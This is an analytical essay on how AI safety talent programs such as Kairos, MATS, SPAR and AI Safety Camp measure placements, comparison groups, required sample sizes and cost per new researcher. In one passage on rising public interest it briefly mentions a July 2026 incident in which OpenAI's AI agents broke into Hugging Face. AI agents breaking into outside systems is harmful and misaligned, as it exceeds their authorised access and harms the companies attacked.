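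c. Staff checked each of these cases by hand. They confirmed that the job was real and that the employer was, in their view, an organization committed to AI safety or AI policy.

About 80 people passed.

This is a good way to count placements because it doesn't depend on survey responses and, unlike Clay's dataset, starts from a program's own records. The manual check removes people the agent wrongly included but doesn't add people it missed, which is one reason to believe Kairos when it calls the count conservative. Staff could estimate how many people the agent missed by checking a random sample of those it rejected. If they checked 100 of 1,000 and found three with safety jobs, the true total would be about 30 higher.

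Kairos did not publish how many past participants' names it gave the agent, although it must know roughly. Eighty placements would be a rate of 16% among 500 participants and 4% among 2,000. Even with the right total, a single rate would be hard to interpret because the programs have grown so fast. SPAR is five times as large as when Kairos adopted it, and Pathfinder, which supports student organizers of AI safety groups, has grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. Many participants have therefore had only a few months to find a job. Measuring each cohort's placement rate one year after the cohort finished would solve this.

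Kairos also does not break down the 80 by program, which matters most for the workshops. It had only recently taken them over, and the students at its June workshop in Oxford had barely had time to graduate or change careers. Kairos does not say whether it searched for people who attended under the previous management, so the 80 could include dozens of workshop alumni or none.

There is also no comparison group. Kairos admits that it is hard to be sure what these people would have done without its programs, but it believes the programs were mainly responsible for a large fraction of the placements. Its reasons are that the programs reach people early, that many of the 80 had taken part in no other AI safety program, and that it surveys participants before and after.

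The second reason addresses a real problem, since several programs often claim credit for the same person. But someone can enter a field without attending any program, and a person who applies to SPAR has usually done some reading first. The surveys could be more informative, but Kairos has not published the questions or the answers. A rise in motivation over three days would show that the workshop had some immediate effect, since little else could have caused it, but not how many people changed jobs as a result. SPAR lasts three months, so a rise in motivation there could also come from the news or from a participant's other plans.

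### Whether workshops are the best last step

Kairos now makes a much stronger claim for workshops than it did when it took over the project, saying that short in-person workshops "seem to be the best intervention we know" for getting people who have already come across the ideas to move into full-time work. It has decided to build a workshops team and run events for new audiences, including mid-career people.

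The claim is plausible and matches Bergal's guess about what in-person programs do. It also fits her story about Adam Kaufman, who had joined Harvard's AI safety reading group and made most of his close friends there. At a retreat, he talked in a hot tub with Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. He then applied to MATS, worked at Redwood through the program and stayed there. He thinks the conversation was probably necessary for getting his current job, and says that without the student group he would have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do.

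Kaufman's story also shows why it is easy to give the last step too much credit. An evaluator who asks what happened just before people changed careers will often find a workshop, because workshops recruit people who are close to changing. The reading group that kept someone interested for two years would look less effective, even if the workshop could not have worked without it.

Suppose 30 students who already know about AI safety attend a $90,000 workshop, and six of them work in the field a year later. That is $15,000 per placement. If 15% of similar students would have entered the field within the year anyway, four or five of the six would have done so without the workshop. The workshop then added one or two people, at about $60,000 per additional entrant. If only 5% would have entered anyway, the cost per additional entrant falls to $20,000. Kairos has published neither how many participants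 work in the field a year later nor an estimate of how many would have entered anyway.

To call workshops the best intervention, Kairos would also need to know how similar students respond to alternatives, such as a call with a career adviser, a place on SPAR or a small grant. It runs both SPAR and the workshops, so it could compare how many undecided participants from each are in full-time work a year later. The comparison would be unfair if the two programs attract different people, but still much better than comparing impressions.

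### Impact within five to nine months

When Kairos started in 2024, it guessed that its most promising participants would take one to three years to have an impact. It worried that three years might be too late if AI advanced quickly. It now estimates five to nine months, and has become keener on supporting students and recent graduates as a result.

The figure covers a select group. Kairos says it is hard to be precise, but that the group might be the top 10% of SPAR participants and the top 30% of Pathfinder participants. It gives no equivalent for the workshops. In a SPAR round of 500 people, the top 10% would be 50 people, and the figure doesn't measure how long the other 450 take. If staff also tend to rate people as promising after seeing them move quickly, the group will look fast whether or not the programs sped them up.

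The average time participants take to enter the field can also look too short, because recent participants who will enter later have not been counted yet. Suppose all of a program's participants enter the field, at times spread evenly over two years. The average time is 12 months, but an evaluator who looks nine months after the program and counts only those who have entered by then will find an average of four and a half months. Kairos does not explain how it measured the time, so it may have avoided this mistake. It could rule the mistake out by reporting what share of each cohort had entered the field after six, 12 and 18 months.

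Kairos also does not define "impact". Its examples of fast movers include people who dropped out of university for direct work and people who left well-paid jobs to study full-time. The second group has taken a large risk but has not yet contributed anything.

How much speed matters depends on the type of work. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that about half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems' research ability. That would be a reason to spend less on beginners, even those who find a job in nine months. But the commenter agreed that the argument applies much less to policy and communications. It also applies less to the workshops than to SPAR, because the workshops are partly meant for generalists, whom Kairos now considers scarcer than researchers.

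### What rising public interest could explain

Kairos mostly attributes the faster moves to a stronger sense of urgency, which its programs may not have caused. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many applicants said they became interested because of recent events, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kairos says that many of the new applications are weaker, but that the number of strong ones has also grown.

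News like this can raise a program's placements even if the program doesn't change. It leads more people to enter the field on their own, and to do so sooner, and some of them will attend a workshop on the way. It also brings more strong applicants for each spot, so a program can fill its cohort with people who have already decided to enter the field.

The invented figures below show how misleading the result can be:

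| Per 100 participants, one year later | 2024 cohort | 2026 cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Would have entered the field anyway | 5 | 15 |
| Entered because of the program | 5 | 2 |
| Placements | 10 | 17 |

Placements rise by 70%, but the number of people the program adds falls by more than half. An organizer who saw only the bottom row would reasonably conclude that the program was improving.

Public interest could also make a workshop more effective. The Hugging Face incident may have left thousands of students worried about AI but unsure what to do, and a workshop is best placed to help such people. The second row would then rise too. Placement counts are consistent with either explanation. Comparing participants with people who applied in the same month but did not attend would help distinguish the two, because both groups would have seen the same news.

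The same problem affects the argument that the whole field would have grown much less without fieldbuilding. 80,000 Hours accepts that some of the growth came from the surge of interest after advanced language models appeared, but it does not estimate how much. The 2023 survey it relies on mostly captured influences from before that surge.

### The $50 million grant

Kairos announced its retrospective along with $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, one of the funder's largest commitments to AI safety fieldbuilding. The grant pays for future work, and earlier money paid for the programs that the 80 placed researchers attended, so dividing $50 million by 80 to get $625,000 does not give the cost per placement. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* records one of the earlier grants, of $886,285. Dividing that by 80 gives about $11,000 per placement,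 which understates the cost because the programs had other funding too.

The new grant also covers much more than workshops. Kairos plans to hire research managers for SPAR, fund regional organizers for student groups, continue a residency for generalists, start an incubator for new organizations in early 2027, and set up a team to pursue short-lived opportunities. It had three staff in January 2026 and aims for 18 by the end of the year. Continuing to run six 30-person workshops every six months, at $3,000 per person, would cost about $2.2 million over two years, or roughly 4% of the grant. The planned expansion would raise that share, but most of the money would still go elsewhere.

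Kairos thanks Bergal and her team for substantially shaping its new strategy, so her praise for its programs is not independent of Kairos's own claims about them.

One reader of the announcement warned about growing too quickly. Another thought Kairos was spreading itself thin and probably overestimated how clear the success criteria were in each new area. The missing denominator and breakdown support the second reader's point, since Kairos has expanded its workshops without publishing a measure of whether they work.

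Another reader asked how Kairos would keep its trainees from helping AI companies move faster. A university group organizer replied that Kairos screens carefully for people who want AI to go well. Like MATS's defenders, the organizer also thought that training even one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably be worthwhile. The reader disagreed, arguing that if the current speed of AI progress requires nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, and high salaries already attract plenty of people to capabilities, a shortage of safety researchers could be holding the companies back. Training one of each might then speed them up. The reader thought that Kairos's other fellowships were more straightforwardly good, but did not know how much of the $50 million would go to them.

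Talent Commons, one of the new projects, could eventually provide better data. It is a database in which fieldbuilding organizations share information about program participants and job applicants, with their consent. Kairos is piloting it in the United States and hopes it will also help track the effects of programs. It could show which programs each person attended and in what order, which would help prevent several programs from taking credit for the same person's career. But anyone can opt out at any time, and people who have left AI safety will have the least reason to stay in the database.

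## Comparison groups: what has been tried and what could be done

Kairos could learn much more from its 80 placements if it also looked up the applicants it rejected. The same AI agent could search for them, and the same staff could check the results. If 10% of participants had safety jobs, a 2% rate among similar rejected applicants would let Kairos claim far more credit than an 8% rate would. Since CFAR's small early trials, few programs have published such a comparison.

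### What 17 programs had published

In a 2026 audit, Laura Thomas-Walters examined how 17 AI safety talent programs evaluate themselves. She was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs. She used AI to search for their claims and extract the figures, then checked every figure against the live web page.

| What the program had published | Programs (of 17) |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, including a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
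| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| A fully loaded cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its outcome claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

ML4Good was not one of the 17, but its assessment has no comparison group either, so adding it would leave the first count at zero.

The 17 entries cover about 14 organizations, because Thomas-Walters listed Kairos and three programs it runs as separate entries. She also counted only published work. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. Those investigations may be good, but outsiders can't check or learn from them.

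Some of the most impressive figures had the least support. LASR Labs, a research program, said in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, but had published no impact report. Talos gave its figure of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) only in a donation appeal. BlueDot Impact said that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but didn't define the term or say how many graduates it had counted.

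Thomas-Walters noticed that the programs with the most money tended to disclose the least, while AI Safety Camp, one of the least funded, had paid for an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd thought the camp did this because it was struggling to raise money, an incentive the better-funded programs lacked. He is probably right, which also means that the main funders have not made public evidence a condition of their support.

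She also said that every program already has a comparison group it could use, because it rejects a large majority of its applicants, scores them numerically and has their contact details. This seems to be true of selective programs such as MATS and ARENA, but it is not true of AI Safety Camp, which accepted about two thirds of applicants to its ninth edition.

### Future Academy and the people it rejected

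One program outside the audit, Future Academy, did follow up with the people it rejected. It was free, was meant for students and people early in their careers, and ran from October 2022 to April 2023. Participants met for four weekends, worked on a project with a mentor and received six coaching sessions. The weekends resembled short residential workshops, but the program was aimed at careers working on any of several global problems, including AI. Twenty-five people started and 21 finished.

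Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective*, which the organizers wrote, compares fellows with rejected applicants. The organizers chose the 30 best applicants they had rejected, excluding those rejected for already being heavily involved in effective altruism. They offered each a $20 gift card to fill in a survey, and 14 did. At least 85% of fellows answered each survey they were sent.

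| | Fellows | Rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Changed career plans in a way they expected to increase their impact | 92% | 71% |
| New contacts they could ask for advice or a favor | 14.2 | 3.2 |
| Satisfaction with the program, or with what they did instead (out of 10) | 9.6 | 6.7 |

The first row shows why a comparison group matters. 92% of Impact Academy's fellows said they had changed their plans for the better, but ten of the 14 rejected applicants (71%) said the same. Most of the fellows might therefore have changed their plans anyway. Chance could also easily produce a gap of 21 percentage points between groups this small.

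Staff also gave each person a career score. Someone with little prospect of working on a priority problem scored 0 or 1, and someone who had a junior job in a priority field, or was looking for one and seemed likely to do well, scored 10. The 21 fellows' scores added up to 79. Impact Academy scaled the 14 rejected applicants' total up to 21 people and got 46.5, around 40% lower.

This comparison has two mistakes. The published counts of fellows' scores add up to 25 people rather than 21, so they seem to include those who dropped out. When staff scaled up the counts for rejected applicants, they also turned two people with a score of 2 into five instead of three. With both mistakes corrected, fellows average 3.2 and rejected applicants 2.1, about a third lower.

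Even this gap depends on very few people's scores. Two of the 14 rejected applicants scored 10, and if two more had, their group's average would have been the higher one.

Several features of the study probably favor the program:

a. Staff had rejected these applicants in favor of the fellows, so they might have done somewhat worse in any case.

b. Nobody scored the rejected applicants at the start, so one can't compare how much each group improved.

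c. Staff scored the fellows after months of contact, but they scored the rejected applicants by looking for relevant words in their survey answers and then checking LinkedIn for the four who seemed promising. They assumed that the other ten had scores of 0 or 1.

Non-response probably biases the comparison in the opposite direction, since rejected applicants who had lost interest were less likely to fill in a survey, but nobody knows which bias is larger.

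The program cost $229,726 including staff pay, or about $11,000 per fellow. Fellows' scores rose by 51 points in total. Staff estimated how much of each fellow's progress was due to the program, and these estimates added up to 22.8 points. The cost was therefore about $10,000 per point attributed to the program, or $100,000 for the ten points that represent one person starting out in a priority field. The corrected comparison with rejected applicants implies a similar effect of about 27 points, but this agreement is only mildly reassuring because the same staff made both sets of judgments.

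Three fellows also reported difficult experiences with an organizer, who had, for example, pushed some effective altruism ideas too hard. These experiences made them less inclined to get involved.

### Conference attendees and people who did not go

Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) compared people who attended EAGxAustralia, a weekend conference on effective altruism held in Melbourne in September 2023, with people who didn't. Fodor and Tidmarsh were on the conference's organizing committee. The conference lasted about as long as a Global Challenges Project workshop, but it was much larger and less structured, and many attendees were already involved in effective altruism.

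Attendees answered 21 questions before the conference and again about six months later. The questions covered attitudes and behavior, such as how many events people had attended, how much they had donated and when they had last applied for a job at an effective altruism organization. No question was about whether the conference had changed the attendees, which reduces the influence of gratitude on their answers. The comparison group came mainly from a mailing list and Facebook groups, and also included people who had been accepted but did not attend.

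Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among attendees. For example, if attendees go from six events to eight and the comparison group goes from three to four, the estimated effect of the conference is one event.

Of the 20 numerical measures, only donations showed a significant difference. Attendees' donations barely changed, while the comparison group's fell by an average of AU$1,263. Fodor and Tidmarsh think this result is spurious, because the second survey did not cover the end of the Australian tax year, when some people make their only donation. Without the donors they suspected of giving only then, the difference was AU$341 and no longer significant.

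The two groups were quite different from the start. Attendees had 12.9 friends in effective altruism on average, compared with 4.9 for the others, and had applied for jobs and grants more recently. Difference-in-differences allows for different starting points but assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the conference. That is doubtful if, as the authors suspect, one group was largely students and the other older professionals. People who already do nearly everything on the list also have little room to do more.

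The sample was small too. About 42% of people dropped out between the surveys, leaving 38 attendees and 40 others. In the discussion, a reader calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on the attitude and behavior scales. A difference of that size could mean that a fifth of attendees had moved up a step, such as from reading an article on the movement's forum every few weeks to reading one every few days. An 80% chance would have required about 200 people in each group.

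The study is reasonable evidence against large changes in the typical attendee's habits, but weak evidence about careers. If the conference had led one attendee in ten to change careers, the sample would have included about four of them, and most of the questions would not have detected the change. The events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the conferences, welcomed the result but did not expect to change its approach, because it thinks much of the value comes from a few people who find a job or a collaborator.

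The evaluation cost about AU$10,000, including some 100 hours of work. Fodor and Tidmarsh recommend that larger conferences go further by taking about 60 borderline applicants and admitting half of them at random.

### Comparing applicants on either side of a threshold

Thomas-Walters proposes a cheaper design that uses decisions programs have already made. Suppose a program scores its applicants and admits everyone with 70 points or more. An applicant with 71 points is probably not much better than a near-miss applicant with 69, but only the first attends. If people just above the threshold later enter the field much more often than people just below it, the program is a likely reason.

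The study would have four main steps:

a. Define success before looking at any careers. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision as the main outcome, with publications as a secondary one.

b. Take the scores and decisions from old applications.

c. Look up everyone near the threshold in public records such as LinkedIn profiles and conference proceedings.

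d. Compare the two sides.

The simplest comparison is between average outcomes for admitted and rejected applicants. A regression discontinuity design estimates how outcomes rise with applicants' scores and measures the jump at the admission threshold. In an invented example, the share of rejected applicants who work in AI safety rises steadily with their score, from 10% among the weakest to 30% just below the threshold. Among admitted applicants, it rises from 45% just above the threshold to 65% among the strongest. If the scores on each side are evenly spread, the averages are 20% and 55%, a gap of 35 points. The jump at the threshold accounts for 15 of those points, and the other 20 are a selection effect.

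Readers of the audit suggested two safeguards. First, the program should publish its definitions and planned analysis before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, it could run the study privately and release it only if the result was flattering. Second, the people who decide whether a job counts as AI safety should not know who attended, a safeguard Future Academy lacked.

### Results from research grants and a start-up accelerator

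Researchers in other fields have used this design on programs that select people competitively. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, applied it to a Dutch grant of €250,000 for researchers who had recently finished a doctorate. The funder ranked applicants by score and funded everyone above a strict threshold. The authors compared the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers:

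| Later outcome | Just below the threshold | Just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, applicants who had narrowly won funding had received about €180,000 more in other research funding than those who had narrowly missed out. Applicants with neighboring ranks elsewhere in the list showed no such gap, so ability is unlikely to explain it.

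But there was no jump in publications or citations. If AI safety fellowships work similarly, attending one could help a person get a job without making her a better researcher. A study of placements alone would miss this, so publications are worth tracking too.

Other studies of grants to young scientists have also found little effect on output. According to *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, publications and citations rose no more among winners of a Russian grant in medicine than among rejected applicants. In the UK, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports that winners later received more research income than non-winners but had similar academic output overall. Women who won, however, gained more citations and influence than women who did not.

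A single threshold study is also not enough to establish the size of an effect. A later replication used data from 14 funding programs in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26% of early winners went on to receive further funding, compared with 15% of early losers. Near the threshold, 20% of winners and 18% of losers did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of the gap among all applicants came from existing differences between winners and losers, and the effect of winning was much smaller than in the Dutch data.

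*The effects of business accelerators on venture performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) used a discontinuity design to study Start-Up Chile, which supports new companies. Some companies received only funding and shared office space, while others also received schooling in entrepreneurship. The full package significantly improved companies' performance, but the study found no evidence that funding and office space helped on their own. AI safety programs also combine several services, and similar comparisons could help funders decide which services to pay for. For example, MATS could compare fellows who narrowly qualified for its funded extension with those who narrowly missed it, although it rejects few extension applicants.

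### How many people a study needs

AI safety programs are much smaller than national grant schemes. Suppose that 50% of people who attend a program work in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 30% of similar people who don't. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates (0.5 and 0.3) and p is their average (0.4). The number 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5% when the program has no effect. The number 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The answer is about 93 people per group. Smaller effects need far larger groups:

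| Attended | Did not attend | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 42 |
| 50% | 30% | 93 |
| 40% | 30% | 356 |
| 10% | 5% | 435 |

The last row might describe a three-day workshop for students, few of whom have found any job 18 months later. Doubling the number who enter the field would be an excellent result, but detecting it would take about 450 participants (15 workshops of 30 people) and as many near-miss applicants.

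These figures are for a simple comparison of two groups. A discontinuity design needs more people because everyone above the threshold attends and nobody below it does, which makes it hard to separate the effect of attending from the effect of a higher score. If scores are spread evenly on both sides of the threshold and outcomes rise with them in a straight line, the design needs about four times as many people, or roughly 370 per group instead of 93.

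No single cohort comes close to that. ARENA takes about 30 people and LASR Labs takes 12 to 16. ML4Good is better placed because it runs many bootcamps. If it compared the eight lowest-ranked people it admitted to each bootcamp with the eight highest-ranked people it rejected, it would have 96 people in each group after a year of 12 bootcamps. That is enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points in a simple comparison. But 20 points would be a lot for eight days of teaching, and detecting 10 points would take nearly four years of bootcamps.

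This is the main argument for pooling programs. Even if programs score applicants on different scales, they could use each applicant's rank relative to the threshold, as Bol and colleagues did in the Dutch study. They would have to agree on what counts as a job in AI safety and how to treat someone whom one program rejected and another admitted. The result would be an average across programs, so it could hide a very good program or a useless one.

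A smaller study could still be worth doing if people interpret it correctly. Suppose that 35% of 50 participants and 30% of 50 near-miss applicants work in the field. The difference is five points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −13 to 23 points. That would make a very large effect unlikely, but it wouldn't show that the program has no effect. Combining several studies of this size would narrow the range.

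### What the threshold would not show

The estimate applies only to people near the threshold, so it leaves out the few best participants, and the ML4Good organizer said the program is run mainly for them. Thomas-Walters accepts this limit. She says the result would help a funder decide whether a program should take 70 people instead of 60, but is less suited to deciding whether the program should exist. Comparing the best participants with admitted applicants who declined their places could also mislead, because many of those applicants may have declined for a better offer.

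Noise in the scores need not undermine the design. When the senior researcher who had rated 60 junior colleagues revisited those ratings, they hardly changed on average, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. If scores are this uncertain, luck largely determines who lands just above or just below a threshold, as the design requires.

Inconsistent admission decisions are more damaging. If staff admit a low-scoring applicant because she impressed them in conversation, the people just above and below the cutoff differ in a way not reflected in their scores. At MATS, each mentor ranks candidates separately, so each list has its own cutoff and an evaluator would have to compare people within lists. Bol and colleagues checked that applicants who narrowly won or missed a grant had similar publication records before the competition. AI safety programs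 could similarly compare applicants' earlier research and courses.

Rejected applicants can also join other programs, as four of Future Academy's 14 did in some form. Suppose that attending any good program raises the chance of entering the field from 30% to 50%, and that 30% of near-miss applicants attend a different one. Then 36% of the comparison group will enter the field, the gap will shrink from 20 points to 14, and the study will need about 195 people per group instead of 93. The smaller gap may be the right one to measure for a funder considering closing one program and keeping the others, since applicants would still have those alternatives, but it underestimates what all the programs achieve together.

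Two other problems could make a program look better than it is. The first is that rejection may discourage applicants. In the Dutch data, applicants who narrowly missed a grant applied for fewer grants later, and not because they had left academia or the country. A near-miss applicant to MATS might give up on AI safety because MATS rejected her. That would not have happened if MATS did not exist, so comparing her with participants would count the harm done by rejection as a benefit of attending. A commenter on the EAGx study made a similar point about people who miss a conference that their friends attend. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would cost AI safety programs almost nothing.

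Competition for the same jobs can also make a comparison with near-miss applicants overstate a program's effect on the field. If ten participants and ten near-miss applicants compete for ten jobs, five people from each group might be hired without the program, and seven participants and three near-miss applicants with it. The study would find rates of 70% and 30%, which looks like a large effect, but ten people would work in the field either way.

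To measure this, Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers after each hire who the other finalists were and what the managers would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. The closest thing she found was a statement by 80,000 Hours that 15 of its headhunting placements were people the hiring organization was not otherwise considering.

### Choosing by lottery

Random admission would remove most of the worries about scores and thresholds. One commenter on the audit proposed that MATS do this for one round, choosing at random among its best applicants. Kidd gave several reasons against it:

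a. He expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so a weaker cohort now could do lasting harm, especially by wasting the time of the best mentors.

b. MATS has no means of making its volunteer mentors accept fellows they did not choose.

c. The most important results, such as new organizations and leading jobs, take six to 18 months to appear.

d. He doubts that the findings would change much. They might help compare fellowships with other ways of spending money, but he does not think that would be particularly high impact.

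The second reason is a strong objection to randomizing a whole cohort but a weaker one to a lottery limited to borderline cases. A mentor with two places could give one to her first choice and draw lots between her second and third choices for the other. If 50 mentors per cohort agreed to this, two cohorts would provide 100 people in each group. The study would need about 93 per group, a quarter of what a discontinuity design requires, because chance alone would decide who was in each group. Some mentors would get their third choice instead of their second, but the difference between the two is small if rankings are as noisy as they seem.

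Applicants who lose a lottery may find it unfair, though a strict ranking also depends partly on luck, and a program could explain the lottery before people apply. One commenter suggested giving those who lose a certificate saying they had been good enough to enter the draw, which could also reduce discouragement.

Kidd's first and third reasons don't apply to a study of past applicants, as Thomas-Walters pointed out. Such a study would not change any cohort or require a mentor to take anyone, and researchers can already look up the careers of people who applied to cohorts that finished two or more years ago. Kidd's last reason is harder to answer, because it depends on whether a funder would act on the result. If MATS turned out to raise the chance of entering the field by two percentage points instead of 20, a funder would very likely consider that when deciding how many more fellows to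 pay for.

Using old applications raises a question of consent, because people submitted them to get into a program, not to take part in research. Thomas-Walters says a program would need either new consent from past applicants or a documented legitimate-interests assessment, a procedure in European data protection law for using personal data without asking each person. She would also replace names with codes and report no individual results. Asking for consent now would bring back non-response. For future cohorts, a checkbox on the application form would be enough. A program that added one for decisions in January 2027 could first look up those applicants' careers in July 2028.

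## What a new researcher costs, and how funders use the figures

Funders have to choose between programs now, well before any follow-up of rejected applicants could help them. The cost figures available to them come from different years and count different things:

| Program | Cost | Counted | Costs included | Source of the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp (2024) | $12,000–$30,000 | Counterfactual entrant | Planned yearly budgets | Publication records and the assessors' judgment |
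| Future Academy (2023) | about $100,000 | Counterfactual entrant (ten career points) | All spending, including staff | Staff estimates for each fellow |
| Future Academy (2023) | $11,000 | Participant | All spending, including staff | None |
| MATS (2024) | about $50,000 | Participant | Not stated | None |
| MATS (2024) | about $64,000 | Placement | Not stated | None |
| ML4Good (undated) | €1,500 | Participant | Teaching, food and venue, perhaps not permanent staff | None |
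| Global Challenges Project (2025) | $2,400–$4,100 | Participant | One grant | None |
| Atlas Fellowship (2023) | $209,000 | QARY | Whole budget, including scholarships | Guesses by staff and practitioners |
| MLSS (2023) | $52,000 | QARY | Program budget | Guesses by staff and practitioners |

The MATS rows are based on a guess by an AI Safety Camp organizer, and the figure in the Global Challenges Project row is one grant divided by the planned number of places. ML4Good also calculated a fully loaded cost per outcome, but its announcement did not include the figure.

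Costs per participant can be compared as prices after adjusting for program length. A day at a Global Challenges Project workshop costs roughly $800 to $1,400 per person. A day at MATS costs about $600, including the stipend, and a day at ML4Good costs less than €200, partly because most participants pay for their own travel. Good Ventures, the foundation of Coefficient Giving's main donors, lists a grant of about $955,000 for ML4Good's bootcamps over two years. If that money paid for 24 bootcamps of 20 people, each place cost about $2,000, which gives some support to the ML4Good figure.

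Only AI Safety Camp and Future Academy have a cost figure per counterfactual entrant, and they define entrants differently. Future Academy's staff scored careers in any priority field. For the camp, Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions. Excluding the camp project itself, 21 had published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp. After removing those with earlier research experience, they judged that eight had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. The camp's figure therefore counts only people who published. It would leave out an alumnus who took a safety job without publishing, but include one who wrote a single paper and left the field. The MATS figure per placement is based on what people said they were working on, so dividing one figure by the other compares publications with jobs.

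The two QARY rows are comparable only with each other.

### AI Safety Camp and MATS on one basis

AI Safety Camp and MATS both have rough placement rates, so we can roughly compare their cost per placement. The camp's ninth edition cost about $150,000, including organizers' pay, or $1,230 per team member. At a placement rate of 12%, that is about $10,000 per placement, compared with $64,000 for MATS.

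Giving both programs the same counterfactual share and the same chance of replacement raises both costs equally and can't change the ranking. The ranking changes only if the shares differ a lot:

| Assumptions | AI Safety Camp | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Every placement counts in full | $10,000 | $64,000 |
| Half are counterfactual, and half of those are not replaced | $40,000 | $256,000 |
| 24% (camp) and 63% (MATS) are counterfactual, and half of those are not replaced | $83,000 | $203,000 |
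| 10% (camp) and 63% (MATS) are counterfactual, and replacement affects half of the camp's and none of MATS's | $200,000 | $102,000 |

There is some evidence for the shares in the third row. Of 24 camp alumni who answered Arb's survey, 17 worked on AI safety at least on the side, and four of those 17 (24%) called the camp pivotal. Among MATS fellows in winter 2023–24, 63% had expected to do something other than alignment research that winter. Both figures are weak evidence about careers, but the MATS figure is less than three times the camp's, and it would have to be more than six times as high for MATS to match the camp's cost per new researcher.

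A funder could still reasonably prefer MATS. One who believes that employers could not have found anyone as good as its alumni, or that a typical MATS alumnus achieves seven times as much as a typical camp alumnus, will end up near the last row. The cost figures are not evidence for or against either belief.

### Costs that the budgets leave out

AI Safety Camp looks cheap partly because its participants mostly work for free. Each works ten hours a week for 13 weeks, or 130 hours in total. Holton and Yagudin found that grants for people learning to do AI safety research averaged $53,000 a year. At that rate, the 130 hours are worth about $3,400, nearly three times what the camp spends on each person. Including the value of this time raises the cost per placement from $10,000 to about $39,000.

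Once participants' time is counted, MATS costs less than twice as much as the camp, rather than more than six times as much, because its stipend already pays for much of its fellows' time. The gap would widen again if the estimate included what fellows could have earned elsewhere. Kidd says many of them had, or could have had, highly paid industry jobs. A funder who cares only about its own budget can ignore these adjustments, but they matter to anyone asking what the field gives up for a new researcher.

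Applicants spend time too. If each of the 2,200 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 spent five hours applying, the total is about 90 hours per place offered, worth roughly $2,400 at the same rate.

Mentors' time is harder to price. If a mentor gives each fellow four hours a week for 12 weeks, and a senior researcher costs $250,000 a year, the time is worth about $6,000 per fellow. That seems too low, because MATS could not get more good mentors just by paying $6,000 per fellow. A better estimate would count the value of what the mentor would otherwise have done, such as their own research or supervising another junior researcher.

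The largest omission is funding after the program. Projects that grew out of AI Safety Camp received about $600,000 in outside grants. Kidd reported in 2024 that 63% of past MATS fellows had applied for money to continue as independent researchers for at least four months, and that 85% of those applicants, or more than half of all past fellows, got it. The share may have fallen since. In the 2025 MATS alumni survey, nine of the ten respondents from the fourth cohort reported later funding, compared with about three in ten from the seventh. The seventh cohort had had less time to get funding, and more of its members may have gone straight into jobs.

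Holton and Yagudin put the cost of funding a researcher at about $80,000 a year. Suppose a program adds a researcher for $30,000 and philanthropists then fund that person for five years. The program accounts for only 7% of the $430,000 total. Halving its cost would save $15,000, and choosing a slightly better researcher could easily be worth more. If a company or government pays the salary instead, the philanthropists pay only for the training.

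Holton and Yagudin compared a new researcher at about $40,000 with a year of an existing researcher's work at $80,000, and tentatively preferred the new researcher. Kidd called this a false equivalence, since a funder can't hire good independent researchers unless somebody trains them first. Holton agreed that training and salaries are complements. A reader pointed out that when a newcomer proposes an excellent project, the funder still pays for its second-best project and drops the weakest one it would otherwise have funded. The gain is how much better the newcomer's project is than the one dropped.

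### How funders decide

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025, includes a third of the organization's AI grantmakers. In 2021 Bergal split her time between this team and technical research grants. She moved to the team full-time because she thought it had several times as much impact as the technical grants, perhaps ten times. She now thinks the technical opportunities are significantly better than they were then. She has no rigorous method for comparing fieldbuilding with direct work, and offers her own and her colleagues' intuitions.

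Coefficient Giving's unpublished reviews of MATS may be better evidence than anything it has published. Kidd suspects that Coefficient Giving's staff judge such programs better than an outside evaluator would, because judging them takes detailed knowledge of the research. But estimating what a program caused takes a different skill, and donors who follow Coefficient Giving's lead don't know whether the reviews used a comparison group.

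Another team at the same funder does use a cost per career change. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes an open call that granted a total of $13.1 million to 28 organizations that help people into high-impact careers. The most common grants went to career advising and fellowship programs with ties to effective altruism. The team judged these by how many high-impact career transitions they could bring about per unit of budget, and compared the result with a minimum standard. Few of the grants were specific to AI safety, since the most common specific focus was global health and development.

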